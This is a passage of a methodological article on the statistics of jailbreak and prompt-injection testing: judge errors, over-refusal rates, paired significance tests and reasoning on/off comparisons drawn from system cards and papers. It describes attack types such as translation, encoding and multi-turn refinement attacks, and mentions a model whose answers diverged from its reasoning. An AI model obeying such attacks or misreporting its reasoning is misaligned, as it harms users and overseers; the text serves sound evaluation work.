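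The correction can produce a negative ASR on small suites. This happens when the judge records fewer successes than its false-positive rate alone would produce on average. If it records one success in 100 attacks, for example, the corrected ASR is (1% − 2%) / 88%, or −1.1%. If the true ASR is 1%, the estimate will be negative about 21% of the time with 100 prompts and about 34% of the time with 37. Testers can report a negative estimate as zero, but they still need an interval, because the true rate could easily be 1% or more.

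The correction also needs a precise false-positive rate, which the tester has to estimate by labelling responses by hand. If *m* of the labelled responses are failed attacks and *f* is the judge's false-positive rate, uncertainty about *f* alone gives the corrected ASR a 95% margin of roughly

1.96 × (1 − true ASR) × √(*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*) / (sensitivity − *f*).

In the example, labels for 100 failed attacks give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way, three times the rate the tester wants to measure. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 950 labels, and reducing it to half a point takes about 3,800. Sensitivity matters much less at low rates. Assuming a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would only raise the corrected ASR from 1.0% to 1.1%. When most attacks succeed, sensitivity matters more, and the tester needs labels for successful attacks instead.

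If the true ASR is low, checking the flagged responses takes far fewer labels. The judge in the example flags about 29 responses out of 1,000, and a person can read all of them and discard the false ones. The reviewer can then check a random 300 of the other 971 for successes the judge missed. If none turn up, there are probably no more than eight among the 971 (at 95% confidence). The ASR for this run is then between 0.9% and 1.7%, after 329 labels instead of several thousand. For a suite of 37 prompts, a person can read every response.

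### Swapping the judge

Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges on 50 harmful requests. The simplest looks for refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third is a language model that follows a written scoring guide. The table gives their results for an attack that translates requests into less common languages and for the repeated plain requests. In both tests, a request could count as a success if just one of its answers passed.

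| ASR per request | Translation attack, three models | Plain requests, 100 tries, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 96.0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 80% |
| Language model with scoring guide | 2.7% | 50% |

The refusal-phrase judge was badly wrong about the translation attack. Of Vicuna's 50 final responses, 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. The classifier recorded no successes for the fictional-scenario attack, while the language model recorded 37.3%, so the classifier was not always the more lenient of the two. Adjusting all the scores up or down can't fix this kind of disagreement.

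Even the 50% for plain requests needs checking, because with 100 tries per request, a false-positive rate of 0.7% per try would alone produce it. Nguyen and colleagues read the answers themselves and put the rate at about 42%, so most of the 50% is probably real. They describe their review as informal and its criteria as subjective.

Verdicts differ just as much between judges in the software that companies use to scan their models. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied Garak, a widely used open-source scanner whose built-in judges mostly match words and patterns. They collected about 23,000 responses from three models and had a language model judge them as well. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. The choice of judge could change the reported ASR by up to ±33%.

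In one category, the verdicts differed 97% of the time. Two judges flipping coins would disagree only about half the time, so this suggests that the judges were applying nearly opposite rules for success, although Erez and colleagues describe disagreement above 50% as close to random. The tester would have to decide what the category is supposed to measure before choosing a more accurate judge.

Erez and colleagues also report that replacing judges in the unstable categories raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. They measured accuracy mainly against labels from another language model, GPT-5.2, which they checked against human labels and found reliable. Part of the gain could still reflect two language models making the same mistakes. Their most useful suggestion is to run two different judges on saved responses and review the categories with the most disagreement more closely. This requires no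 new attacks, but it can't reveal an error that both judges make.

### One attack, many settings

The rate also depends on how the tester configures each attack. Many automated attacks have adjustable settings, such as the number of rounds or the starting template, and a fixed suite often includes only one version of each. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested small, open models on 100 HarmBench requests, using two kinds of attack at many settings. One kind repeatedly refines its prompts and the other encodes the request.

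| Attack and model | Settings tried | ASR at best setting | Average ASR | Requests broken at any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Refinement, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Encoding, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Encoding, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

For the encoding attack on Llama, a tester could report a block rate of 83% at the attack's most effective setting or 97% at an average one. Only 57% of the requests were blocked under all 36 settings. Maple and colleagues recommend publishing the rate for every setting, the average, and the share of requests that succeeded under at least one setting.

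The average is the weakest of these numbers because it depends on which settings the researchers chose to include. Adding ten useless settings would lower it without making the attack less dangerous. The last column involves an unequal number of tries, since 36 settings give the attacker 36 chances. Running the best setting 36 times would show how much of the increase comes from varying the settings and how much from trying repeatedly.

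False positives probably don't explain the 100% figure for Mistral, though they could also build up over 36 tries. At 15 of the 36 settings, the judge recorded no successes on the 100 requests. It made no false positives in those 1,500 responses, so its false-positive rate is probably low, at least on responses of that kind.

### The companion rate on harmless requests

Over-refusal can inflate a block rate even when the verdicts and prompts are sound. The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026 therefore combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, giving more weight to the first. The harmless requests concern the same types of harm as the harmful ones. The index draws on four public tests and a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis limited it to harms that almost everyone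 condemns and left out subjects such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgment. This should also reduce the number of "harmful" prompts that break no rule.

A combined score is convenient for ranking, but models that behave very differently can get the same score. Suppose the score is a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on refusing harmful requests and 30% on answering harmless ones. A model that refused every request would get 70 points, and so would a model that refused 70% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones. Readers need both rates as well as the combined score.

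*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), one of the tests that Artificial Analysis adapted, shows how much the second rate can add. It contains 1,010 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime, each with a harmless counterpart. It scores models from 0 to 100 on the risk in their answers and on over-refusal.

| Model | Average risk score | Over-refusal score |
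|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score of these four models, all of which are now old. But o1's score was fairly close, and it over-refused only about a quarter as often, so many companies would have preferred it. Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard ranks models by risk and shows the over-refusal score alongside, so readers can weigh the two themselves.

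The harmless requests have to be difficult enough to reveal over-refusal, since almost any model will answer a question about cooking pasta. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, XSTest uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous and pairs them with unsafe lookalikes. A jailbreak suite should also present some harmless requests in the same disguises as the harmful ones. Otherwise, a model that refuses all role-play could get an excellent block rate and show no over-refusal on ordinary questions.

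Over-refusal rates also depend on a judge. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes a version of this over-refusal test that searches for refusal phrases, the approach that failed on the translation attack. Such a judge could count a useless answer to a harmless request as help because it contains no refusal phrase.

### The baseline without the attack

To measure a jailbreak's effect, a tester also has to send the same requests without it. Nguyen and colleagues' language-model judge recorded successes for 24% of plain requests to Vicuna but only 6% of translated ones, so the translation attack made harmful answers less common. A tester who saw only the 6% might have credited the model with resisting an attack that didn't work.

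MLCommons' Resilience Gap uses the same comparison. Goel and colleagues measured it on 39 open-weight text models with 1,200 prompts. The average share of safe responses fell from 79.89% without jailbreaks to 60.07% with them, a gap of 19.8 points, and every model did worse under attack. A tester who reported only the second figure would have blamed the jailbreaks for all the unsafe responses, about 40%, when about 20% were unsafe without them.

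Of the 12 types of harm, sexual content had the lowest share of safe responses both before the attacks (59.28%) and under them (52.87%). It also had the smallest gap between the two, at 6.4 points, so a small gap does not by itself show that the models were resilient. The size of the gap also depends on the mix of attacks, because the benchmark weights them all equally, even though some had almost no effect and a real attacker would use the ones that work.

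Judge errors are a more serious problem for these figures. On 921 labelled items, the judge wrongly marked 29.7% of safe responses as violations and missed 17.1% of real violations. If those error rates applied to the plain prompts, the Rogan-Gladen correction would turn the average violation rate of 20.1% into −18%. With 39 models and 1,200 prompts, chance can't explain a result that far below zero. The judge must have wrongly marked a smaller share of safe responses on the plain prompts than on the labelled set, which Goel and colleagues had altered with the attack techniques.

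That difference could account for part of the gap. Suppose the judge wrongly flagged 15% of safe responses to plain prompts and 29.7% of safe responses under attack, and recognized 82.9% of violations in both cases. The true violation rates would be about 7.5% and 19.2%, and the gap would be about 12 points instead of 20. Goel and colleagues say the judge is not accurate enough for a full release of the benchmark, and they grade each model relative to a reference model to reduce the effect of the judge's errors. This helps only if the judge has similar error rates on both models. Separate hand labels for plain and attacked responses would show how much of the gap is real.

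## Telling a real difference from noise: two versions, or reasoning on and off

A developer who runs one suite on two versions of a model will usually get slightly different block rates, even if the versions are equally secure. In Holistic AI's audit, o1 blocked all 37 jailbreaks and GPT-4.5 blocked 36. That one extra block could be luck, so it isn't enough to show that o1 is more secure. The same problem arises when a tester runs one model with reasoning on and then off.

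Comparing the two versions' results prompt by prompt is nearly always better than comparing their totals. Some jailbreaks are much stronger than others, which adds noise to a comparison of totals but mostly cancels out when both versions are tested on the same prompt.

### Comparing the totals

The standard test for two totals divides the difference between the attack success rates by the standard error it would have if the versions were equally secure:

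*z* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂) / √(*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two observed ASRs, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of prompts, and *r* is the ASR of both runs combined. The p-value is the chance that two equally secure versions would differ by at least this much. Testers usually call a difference significant if *p* is below 0.05, which here means a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction. The formula relies on the normal curve, so it works badly when few attacks succeed. Fisher's exact test avoids this by counting every way the successful attacks could have fallen across the two runs.

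Together, o1 and GPT-4.5 let through one attack. With only one success, the split would be this uneven even if the models were equally secure, so the p-value is 1. The result isn't evidence that the models are equal either. A 95% interval for the difference, calculated by combining the two Wilson intervals, runs from 7 points in GPT-4.5's favor to 14 points in o1's.

A model has to fail at least six of 37 prompts to differ significantly from a perfect score. Six failures give *p* = 0.025, and five give *p* = 0.054. DeepSeek's R1 failed 25, far more than the minimum.

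A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns that a badly underpowered experiment can't provide useful evidence that one model is slightly better than another. For 80% power at the 5% level, each version needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

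prompts, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true ASRs and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Telling an ASR of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 prompts per version. Most of the suites in this field are smaller than that, and the difference is a doubling of the risk.

### Comparing prompt by prompt

When two versions face the same prompts, the prompts with the same result on both don't help show which version is better. McNemar's test, from 1947, therefore uses only the discordant pairs, the prompts that succeed against one version and fail against the other.

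Let *b* be the number of prompts that succeed only against the old version and *c* the number that succeed only against the new one. If the versions are equally secure, each discordant pair is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the chance that *b* + *c* fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the real results:

*p* = 2 × P(*X* ≤ the smaller of *b* and *c*), where *X* ~ Binomial(*b* + *c*, ½),

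with a maximum of 1.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a small example with two methods and 20 tasks. Seven tasks are solved by both methods and four by neither. Of the other nine, the new method alone solves eight and the old one alone solves one. The chance of a split at least that uneven in nine fair coin tosses is 20/512 (*p* = 0.039). Fisher's test on the totals, 15 and 8 out of 20, gives *p* = 0.054. The evidence is a little stronger with pairing because the paired test ignores the 11 tasks on which the methods agree.

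With *m* discordant pairs, the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2 × (½)^*m*, which occurs when all of them favor the same side. That is 0.0625 for five pairs and 0.031 for six, so a result can't be significant at the 5% level with fewer than six discordant pairs. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), which compares two chatbots question by question, skips the test when there are fewer than five, but the minimum should be six at that level.

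Many papers use a quicker approximation instead of the exact test. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), for example, calculates (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*) and looks up the result in a chi-square table. For a split of eight to one, this gives a p-value of 0.046. Leaving out the "− 1", as some versions do, gives 0.020, about half the exact value.

The choice between the approximation and the exact test can matter even with a large set of questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two open models on about 10,000 shared questions and got a p-value of 0.049 from the approximation and 0.054 from the exact test. No decision should depend on which side of 0.05 such a p-value falls. But the exact test takes one line of code, so a tester with a small suite has no reason to approximate.

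If one model has a perfect score, you can work out the paired result from the totals. GPT-4.5 failed on one attack and o1 failed on none, so there is only one discordant pair, and McNemar's test also gives a p-value of 1.

### How much pairing saves

The number of prompts a paired test needs depends on *d*, the share of prompts with different results on the two versions. For a true difference of δ between the ASRs, 80% power takes about

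*N* = 7.85 × (*d* − δ²)/δ²

prompts. If the two ASRs are 5% and 10%, *d* could be anything from 5% to 15%. It is 5% if every prompt that beats the better version also beats the worse one. It is 14% if the results are unrelated, and 15% if no prompt beats both.

| True ASRs | Prompts needed if results are unrelated | Prompts needed with the most overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,671 | 1,562 |
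| 5% and 10% | 432 | 150 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 | 71 |

The middle column also gives the number of prompts per version that an unpaired test needs, so pairing doesn't increase the power if the two versions' results are unrelated, though it still lets the tester write 432 prompts instead of 864. If no prompt jailbreaks both versions, the paired test needs 463 prompts and is slightly worse, but this is unlikely for two versions of the same model.

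The real reduction is probably near the middle of that range. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired test, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. At the median ratio, the 430 prompts would fall to about 200. Those were tests of ability, though, and a developer can get a better estimate of *d* by comparing two earlier versions on its own attack suite.

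Planning a paired test with a calculator for unpaired tests is risky. Kotawala shows that an apparently sensible adjustment to the output of several common calculators gives about half the number of questions needed. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a modest correlation, the adjusted output is 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028. A test half the intended size has about a 50% chance of finding the difference, rather than 80%.

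The formulas can also give impossible answers on small suites. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, has about 26 items per language. It reports that if two systems disagree on 25% of those items, their scores must differ by 34 points for the test to reliably detect the difference at the 1% level. But systems that disagree on 25% of the items can differ by at most 25 points, so 26 items can't reliably show any difference between them. The paper is right not to rank systems within a language, and the reason is stronger than the 34-point figure suggests.

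The same limit applies to Holistic AI's 37 prompts. If two versions disagree on 10% of them, there are about four discordant pairs, too few for a significant result even if the same version blocks all four prompts.

Rewordings of one jailbreak should still count as a single result, because pairing doesn't correct for clustering. Otherwise, six rewordings that succeed only against the new version would count one weakness as six discordant pairs. Kotawala found that a benchmark couldn't reliably separate four of the nine neighboring pairs in a leaderboard's top ten, and that allowing for similarity within subjects raised the number to six.

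### When each prompt runs several times

McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no result per prompt. A tester who runs each prompt ten times on each version should instead calculate each prompt's success rate on each version, subtract one rate from the other, and treat the differences as the data. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. The tester doesn't need to match individual runs across versions.

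On Anthropic's 61 malicious coding prompts, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the time and Claude Opus 5 refused 89.00%, a difference of 3.4 points. The published averages don't show whether this difference is more than chance, because its standard error depends on whether the two models tend to fail to refuse the same prompts. If they fail on different prompts, and half the variance in each model's results comes from differences between prompts, the standard error is about 3.9 points and the difference is well within chance. If they fail on the same prompts, with the same share of variance, the standard error could be as low as 1.3 points, and the difference would be significant. Treating all 610 runs of each model as independent gives 1.7 points, which could be too high or too low.

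A sign-flip test suits small suites because it doesn't rely on the normal curve. The tester flips the signs of the prompts' differences in every possible combination and records how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. With one run per prompt, this gives the same result as McNemar's exact test. As with that test, at least six prompts have to show some difference for the result to be significant.

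Testers can find a real change on one prompt without finding a change across the suite as a whole. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds in 0 of 10 runs on the old version and 10 of 10 on the new one, while results on the other 60 prompts stay the same. Fisher's test on that prompt gives a p-value of about 0.00001, so the weakness has almost certainly returned. But the average difference across the suite is exactly one standard error from zero, as it always is when a single prompt accounts for the whole change. The results are good evidence that the new version is weaker against that jailbreak, but very poor evidence that it is weaker against jailbreaks in general.

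### More comparisons, more false alarms

At the 5% level, a test of two equally secure versions gives a false alarm up to 5% of the time. If a developer divides a suite into 12 types of harm and tests each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% (1 − 0.95^12), assuming the tests are independent and each has a 5% error rate. The real figure is lower on small suites, because a category with fewer than six discordant pairs (attacks that only one version blocks) can't produce a significant result.

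The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 12 categories, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0042, so a significant result needs at least nine discordant pairs instead of six, even when all of them point in the same direction. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't significant. It controls false alarms just as well and sometimes finds more real differences, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, combines Holm's procedure with McNemar's test.

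Large differences remain significant after these corrections. *PolyRoute* compares 13 systems, which makes 78 pairs. It found 55 significant differences at the 1% level, and 48 of them remained significant after it divided that threshold by 78.

A strict correction may not be worth it for a regression suite, because a developer who demands nine discordant pairs in a category will miss weaknesses that a few more runs would confirm. The developer should instead respond to an uncorrected alarm by collecting new data on that category and judging it on the new data alone. A company that wants to publish a claim, such as that reasoning reduces the attack success rate, should choose the main comparison before the test and label everything else as exploratory.

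Adding prompts until the p-value drops below 0.05 also produces false alarms, because each check is another chance for random variation to push it below the threshold. If a result only just reaches 0.05 and the true difference is exactly as large as the observed one, repeating the test with the same number of prompts has only about a 50% chance of reaching significance again. By Kotawala's measure, such a test has about half as many prompts as it should.

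### Changing only the reasoning setting

A test of reasoning should change only the reasoning setting and keep the model, prompts, system prompt, safeguards, judge and number of attempts the same. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, often including rules about harmful requests. The tester should also alternate between the two settings over the same few days, because a provider could change a hosted model between runs.

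Safeguards need to be the same in both runs, and preferably off. In Anthropic's prompt-injection test in coding environments, an attacker succeeded on 7.03% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 with thinking on and 17.44% with thinking off, a gap of 10.4 points. The gap was 2.0 points when probes checked the incoming material. In the browser test, no attack got past Anthropic's strongest safeguards when the model was Opus 5, so those results can't be used to measure the effect of thinking. A company may well care most about the protected product, but testing only that product reveals little about the effect of reasoning.

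"Reasoning on" can cover many settings, because testers can often choose a token limit or an effort level. Outside users who tried Opus 5 before its release told Anthropic that it sometimes performed worse at higher effort levels. They were describing ordinary work, but refusals may not improve steadily with effort either. The tester should choose the setting in advance, report it, and count each additional setting as another comparison.

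A model that reasons at length can reach its token limit before it answers, and the tester needs a rule for counting these cases. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks succeed with reasoning off. With reasoning on, six succeed, 84 fail and 10 produce no answer. The ASR with reasoning on is 6% if the tester counts the empty answers as blocks and 6.7% if the tester drops them. If all 10 would have been harmful with a higher token limit, the ASR is 16%, and reasoning appears to raise it rather than lower it.

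Rerunning the unfinished prompts with a higher limit is best. Dropping them from both runs keeps the pairs intact, but the prompts that cause the longest reasoning may also be the hardest. Counting them as blocks is reasonable if the product has the same limit, since its users wouldn't get an answer either.

Missing results are easy to overlook in published tables. In Anthropic's test of harmful computer-use tasks, Sonnet 5 has a refusal rate of 84.68%. That matches 188 refusals out of 222, but no whole number out of 224 (112 tasks with thinking on and off), so two results may be missing. This would hardly change the average, but a couple of missing prompts could easily matter in a paired test with six discordant pairs.

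The tester must also decide whether to show the judge only the answer or the reasoning as well. A model might work through the details of a harmful request and then refuse it, and a judge shown both could count this as a successful attack. A model might also reason its way to a refusal and then comply. In Opus 5's training transcripts, Anthropic found cases where the model gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. If users never see the reasoning, the main score should come from the answer alone. If the product displays the reasoning, harmful details there count too, and the tester should report them separately.

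Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for the judge to tell the two settings apart. Answers may still be longer or more carefully worded after reasoning, so the tester needs to check the judge's error rates in both settings.

### Why another model is no substitute

Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that doesn't reason can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two also differ in their training. In Holistic AI's audit, o1 blocked 37 of the jailbreaks and R1 blocked 12, though both reasoned before answering. GPT-4.5, which doesn't, blocked 36. Reasoning would seem to make a model block far fewer jailbreaks if we compared GPT-4.5 with R1, but to make almost no difference if we compared it with o1.

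The system card for Opus 5 contains an even clearer example. In its browser test, prompt injections succeeded on 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 with thinking on and 4.30% against Opus 5 with thinking off. Comparing those two figures doesn't isolate the effect of thinking, because the model changed too. With thinking on, Opus 5 has an ASR of 3.70%, less than one point below its result with thinking off. Nearly all of the 25-point gap between the first two figures must therefore come from differences between the models.

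### Attacks tuned to one setting

Even when both settings get the same prompts, the comparison is biased if somebody chose those prompts because they worked in one setting. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 candidate jailbreaks on a model. With reasoning off, 100 succeed. With reasoning on, 100 also succeed, and 50 of them are the same. The settings are equally secure against these candidates. But if the tester builds a suite from the 100 that worked with reasoning off, the ASR will be 100% with reasoning off and 50% with reasoning on. There will be 50 discordant pairs in one direction and none in the other, so McNemar's test will give a p-value near zero. The difference on those 100 prompts isn't due to chance, but it results from how the tester chose them.

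An automated attacker that is optimized against one setting creates the same bias. Researchers can avoid it by collecting half the attacks against each setting and reporting the halves separately, or by collecting all of them on an unrelated model. In the example, a suite with all 150 successful prompts would give both settings an ASR of 67%.

In its June system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that Sonnet 4.6's rate in the coding test isn't directly comparable with the other models' rates, because the attacker had trained against Sonnet 4.6. The attacker succeeded on 12.71% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6 with thinking on and 45.26% with thinking off. Anthropic doesn't say which setting the attacker trained against. If it trained mainly with thinking off, that could explain part of the difference.

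### Thinking on and off in the Opus 5 system card

The July card for Opus 5 reports three prompt-injection tests with thinking on and off for three models. The attacker got 200 attempts at each scenario in the coding and computer-use tests, and 10 in the browser-use test. For each setting, the card gives the number of scenarios the attacker broke at least once, but not which ones. A reader therefore can't count the discordant pairs directly, but can use the totals to work out the minimum and maximum number possible.

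In the coding test, the attacker broke 13 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with thinking on and eight with thinking off. If all eight were among the 13, there would be five discordant pairs, all in the same direction, and the p-value would be 0.06. If none were, the discordant pairs would split 13 to eight, and the p-value would be 0.38. Each scenario that the attacker broke in both settings removes one discordant pair from each side, so the evidence gets stronger as the overlap grows.

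Sometimes the totals alone show that some scenarios were broken in both settings. Of the 40 coding scenarios, the attacker broke 23 with Opus 4.8's thinking on and 38 with it off, so at least 21 (23 + 38 − 40) must have been broken both times. The table applies this method to all nine comparisons, using the results without added safeguards.

| Prompt-injection test and model | Scenarios broken, thinking on | Scenarios broken, thinking off | Lowest possible *p* | Highest possible *p* |
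|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (40), Opus 5 | 13 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Coding (40), Opus 4.8 | 23 | 38 | 0.00006 | 0.0007 |
| Coding (40), Sonnet 5 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Computer use (14), Opus 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Computer use (14), Opus 4.8 | 7 | 9 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Computer use (14), Sonnet 5 | 4 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Browser use (129), Opus 5 | 11 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Browser use (129), Opus 4.8 | 81 | 60 | 0.000001 | 0.06 |
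| Browser use (129), Sonnet 5 | 9 | 7 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

In the nine comparisons, the attacker broke more scenarios with thinking on in four, more with thinking off in four, and the same number in one. Seven of the nine can't reach significance, no matter how much the scenarios broken with thinking on overlap with those broken with thinking off. The two that can are both for Opus 4.8, and the attacker broke more scenarios with thinking on in one and with thinking off in the other.

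In the coding test, Opus 4.8 was more secure with thinking on than with it off. The p-value is below 0.001 whatever the overlap, so the difference remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.0056.

In the browser test, Opus 4.8 was less secure with thinking on. The p-value is 0.06 at the least favorable overlap, which would require the attacker to have broken all 129 scenarios in at least one setting and only 12 in both. If the overlap were no greater than chance, about 38 scenarios would have been broken in both settings, and the p-value would be about 0.01. A scenario that is weak in one setting is probably weak in the other too, so the true p-value is likely to be smaller still. To pass the stricter threshold, about 45 scenarios would need to have been broken in both settings.

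Both differences are therefore probably real on these tests, so neither supports a general statement about thinking and prompt injection in Opus 4.8. The tests used different scenarios and different attacks. Software trained on earlier models attacked the coding scenarios, while the browser attacks came from professional testers. If those testers developed their attacks against models with thinking on, that alone could make thinking look harmful. Anthropic doesn't say whether thinking was on when either set of attacks was developed, and it gives no reasoning budget or truncation rule for the tests.

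### Attempts and scenarios can disagree

The success rates per attempt sometimes suggest much stronger conclusions. In the computer-use test, attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded on 2.25% of attempts with thinking on (about 63 of 2,800) and 6.04% with thinking off (about 169 of 2,800). If all the attempts were independent, the chance of a difference this large between equally secure settings would be less than one in a billion.

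But the attempts cover only 14 scenarios, and nearly all of the 106 extra successes could have come from one of them. Thinking may well have helped in that scenario. A company that wants to know whether thinking will help in its own product has 14 data points, and on those the p-value is at least 0.25.

The two measures can give opposite results. With thinking on, Opus 4.8 had a higher ASR per attempt in computer use (7.14% versus 6.21%), but the attacker broke fewer scenarios (seven versus nine). Anyone who chose which measure to emphasize after seeing these numbers could argue for either setting.

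Counting broken scenarios can miss a difference, because the count stops rising once the attacker has broken everything. In the coding test for Sonnet 4.6, the attacker broke 36 of 40 scenarios with thinking on and all 40 with it off. Since every scenario broke with thinking off, exactly four pairs are discordant, which gives a p-value of 0.125. Yet the ASR per attempt was 33 percentage points higher with thinking off. Even if each scenario's rate varied as much as those averages allow, the difference would be about three standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be luck, though it could still come from the attacker's training. The best analysis for all these tests would use the difference in success rate for each scenario, which Anthropic could calculate from its results.

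With thinking off, Opus 5's attack success rate in computer use rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic added its probes. This was one more success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic rightly calls the difference indistinguishable from noise. The same caution applies to comparing thinking on and off. Without probes, there were 15 successes with thinking on and 11 with it off, and in each run they all came from a single scenario. Opus 5's coding results, 0.56% and 0.41%, aren't significantly different even if all 8,000 attempts in each setting are treated as independent.

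### When a table averages the two settings

Most of the card's safety tests can't be analyzed even this far, because they pool the two settings on the API. For single-message harmful requests, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 responded harmlessly 96.34% of the time, with a margin of 0.16 points. If the two settings have equal weight, the harmful response rate could be 3.66% in both, or 0% in one and 7.3% in the other. The margin applies only to the average, so a customer who always uses one setting could see a quite different rate.

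Averaging also complicates comparing the API result with the one from Anthropic's consumer chatbot, where Opus 5 scored 98.54%. Anthropic credits the improvement to the safety instructions in the chatbot's system prompt. That is plausible, but thinking is always on in the chatbot, so the two results differ in both the system prompt and the share of runs with thinking. Running the API test with thinking on and no system prompt would separate the two effects.

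Scores with thinking on and with thinking off can change by different amounts from one version to the next. In the card's test of political even-handedness, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 mainly because of gains with thinking off. Reporting only the average of the two settings would have made this look like a general improvement.

Comparisons between models can have the same problem. For harmful computer-use tasks, the rates for Opus and Sonnet models average runs with thinking on and off, while the rates for Mythos models come only from runs with thinking on. Mythos 5 refused 85.71% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 refused 81.70%. The difference in thinking settings could account for some, all or none of that four-point gap.

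## Whether reasoning makes jailbreaks harder or easier

Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of multi-turn jailbreaks against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast from 88% to 43%. It raised the success rate of single-prompt jailbreaks against Alibaba's Qwen3-32B from 31% to 42%. Both differences are too large to be chance, so reasoning doesn't consistently make jailbreaks harder or easier. How a model has learned to use its reasoning probably matters more than whether it reasons, but the evidence for this is still indirect.

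### How reasoning could help a model refuse

A model that answers immediately commits to helping or refusing within its first few words. Reasoning first lets a model restate the request, work out the real purpose of a fictional role, and recall the rules from its training. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a 2024 training method, builds on this idea by teaching models to reason about written safety rules before they answer.

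*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this explanation. Across 19 reasoning models, those that more often recognized the user's intent early in their reasoning gave much less risky answers (a rank correlation of about −0.95). But better models may do well on both measures, so the correlation doesn't prove that recognizing intent made the answers safer.

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) found the largest reported benefit from reasoning. Young had DeepSeek V3.1 attack ten language models, including itself. The attacker held several conversations at once, dropped the unpromising ones and revised its messages after each reply. It succeeded on 97 of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench against Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, but on only 42 against Kimi K2 Thinking. The difference is 55 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 44 to 64.

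The 55-point gap combines the effect of reasoning with the effect of anything else Moonshot AI changed between the two models. Young attributes the whole gap to reasoning, arguing that the models share their architecture, size and training data. But Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking as a separate model, and Young gives no evidence that the training was the same.

The attacker also sent different numbers of messages to different models. It sent 1,269 to Kimi K2 and broke a request about once every 13 messages. It sent 2,804 to Kimi K2 Thinking and broke a request about once every 67. That is good evidence that Kimi K2 Thinking was harder to break. But OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B received 8,038 messages and was broken about once every 103. By that measure it was harder to break than Kimi K2 Thinking, yet its attack success rate was 78% because the attacker sent it so many more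 messages. The search drops conversations that are going badly, so it probably stopped early on Kimi K2 Thinking. A more persistent attacker might have broken many more than 42 requests.

DeepSeek V3.1 also judged the answers, and only a harm score of 10 out of 10 counted as a success. A second judge, Llama-Guard-3, gave the same verdict on 78.8% of a sample of 500 conversations. In 74 of the 106 disagreements, only DeepSeek rated the conversation harmful. Young argues that this tendency strengthens the findings, but a judge that overcounts successes makes models look more vulnerable than they are. Still, errors at that rate could explain a 55-point gap only if almost all of them were in one of the two models' results.

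The Grok comparison is better controlled. Conley and Chang describe it as one model with a reasoning flag switched on or off. With reasoning on, the multi-turn attack success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, a drop of 44.83 points. On 2,006 single prompts, it fell from 34.15% to 23.98%. Even if each of the roughly 97 multi-turn conversations counts as one result, the margin of error on the multi-turn drop is only about 12 points either way. Grok with reasoning on still had the third-highest multi-turn attack success rate of the 15 models in the study.

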